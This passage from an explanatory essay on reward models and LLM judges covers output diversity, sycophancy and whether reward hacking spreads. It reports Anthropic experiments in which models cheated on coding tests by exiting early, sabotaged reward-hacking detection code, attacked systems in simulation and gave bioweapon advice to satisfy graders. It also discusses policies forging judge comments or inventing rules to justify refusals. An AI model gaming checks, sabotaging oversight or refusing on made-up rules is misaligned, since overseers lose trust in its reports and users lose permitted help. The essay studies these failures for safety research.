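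How much diversity the policy keeps depends on how the judge's verdict becomes a reward. If the reward is the judge's probability, and this matches the labellers' split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the policy writes A 88% of the time. If the judge only names A the winner, so that A earns 1 and B earns 0, the policy writes A more than 99.99% of the time. Reasoning judges tend towards the second case because their probabilities collapse towards 0 or 1. These figures assume the same β throughout. The difference between formats may be smaller in practice, because developers adjust β to the scale of the reward and GRPO divides that scale out.

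Style narrows under both formats, as the "galactic" stories and the identical opening lines showed. Developers could instruct a judge to reward variety, but this would work only if the judge read answers to many prompts together.

Some differences in users' preferences require more than one policy. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI conceded that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users and said it would let them choose between several. A reward model that takes principles as input, as in *RLBFF*, would suit this plan, since developers could use the same reward model to train each personality with different principles.

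### Can reward hacking spread?

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks can make a model misaligned in other ways. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks whose tests it could fool, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

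In a later, larger experiment, Anthropic trained a model in 80 environments known to be hackable. The model attacked outside computer systems in simulations and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It appeared aligned where there was no clear grader. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its audits before release failed to reveal severe misalignment in its models, and that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

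The rewards in the November study came from test programs rather than a learned model of human preferences, so the result does not carry over directly to learned reward models. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. That misalignment apparently depended on whether the cheating counted as wrong, so the result might carry over to cases where exploiting a learned reward model also counts as wrong.

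By that logic, a policy that learns to pad its answers or open every reply with "Okay" should pick up little wider misalignment, because nothing marks these habits as cheating. Forging a judge's comments or inventing a rule to justify a refusal is much closer to fooling a test. Policies mostly learn the first kind of exploit from scalar reward models and often learn the second from generative judges, so judges could carry the greater risk of spreading misalignment. This is speculation, but researchers could check it with little extra work by running Anthropic's misalignment tests on policies that have already learned to deceive a judge.
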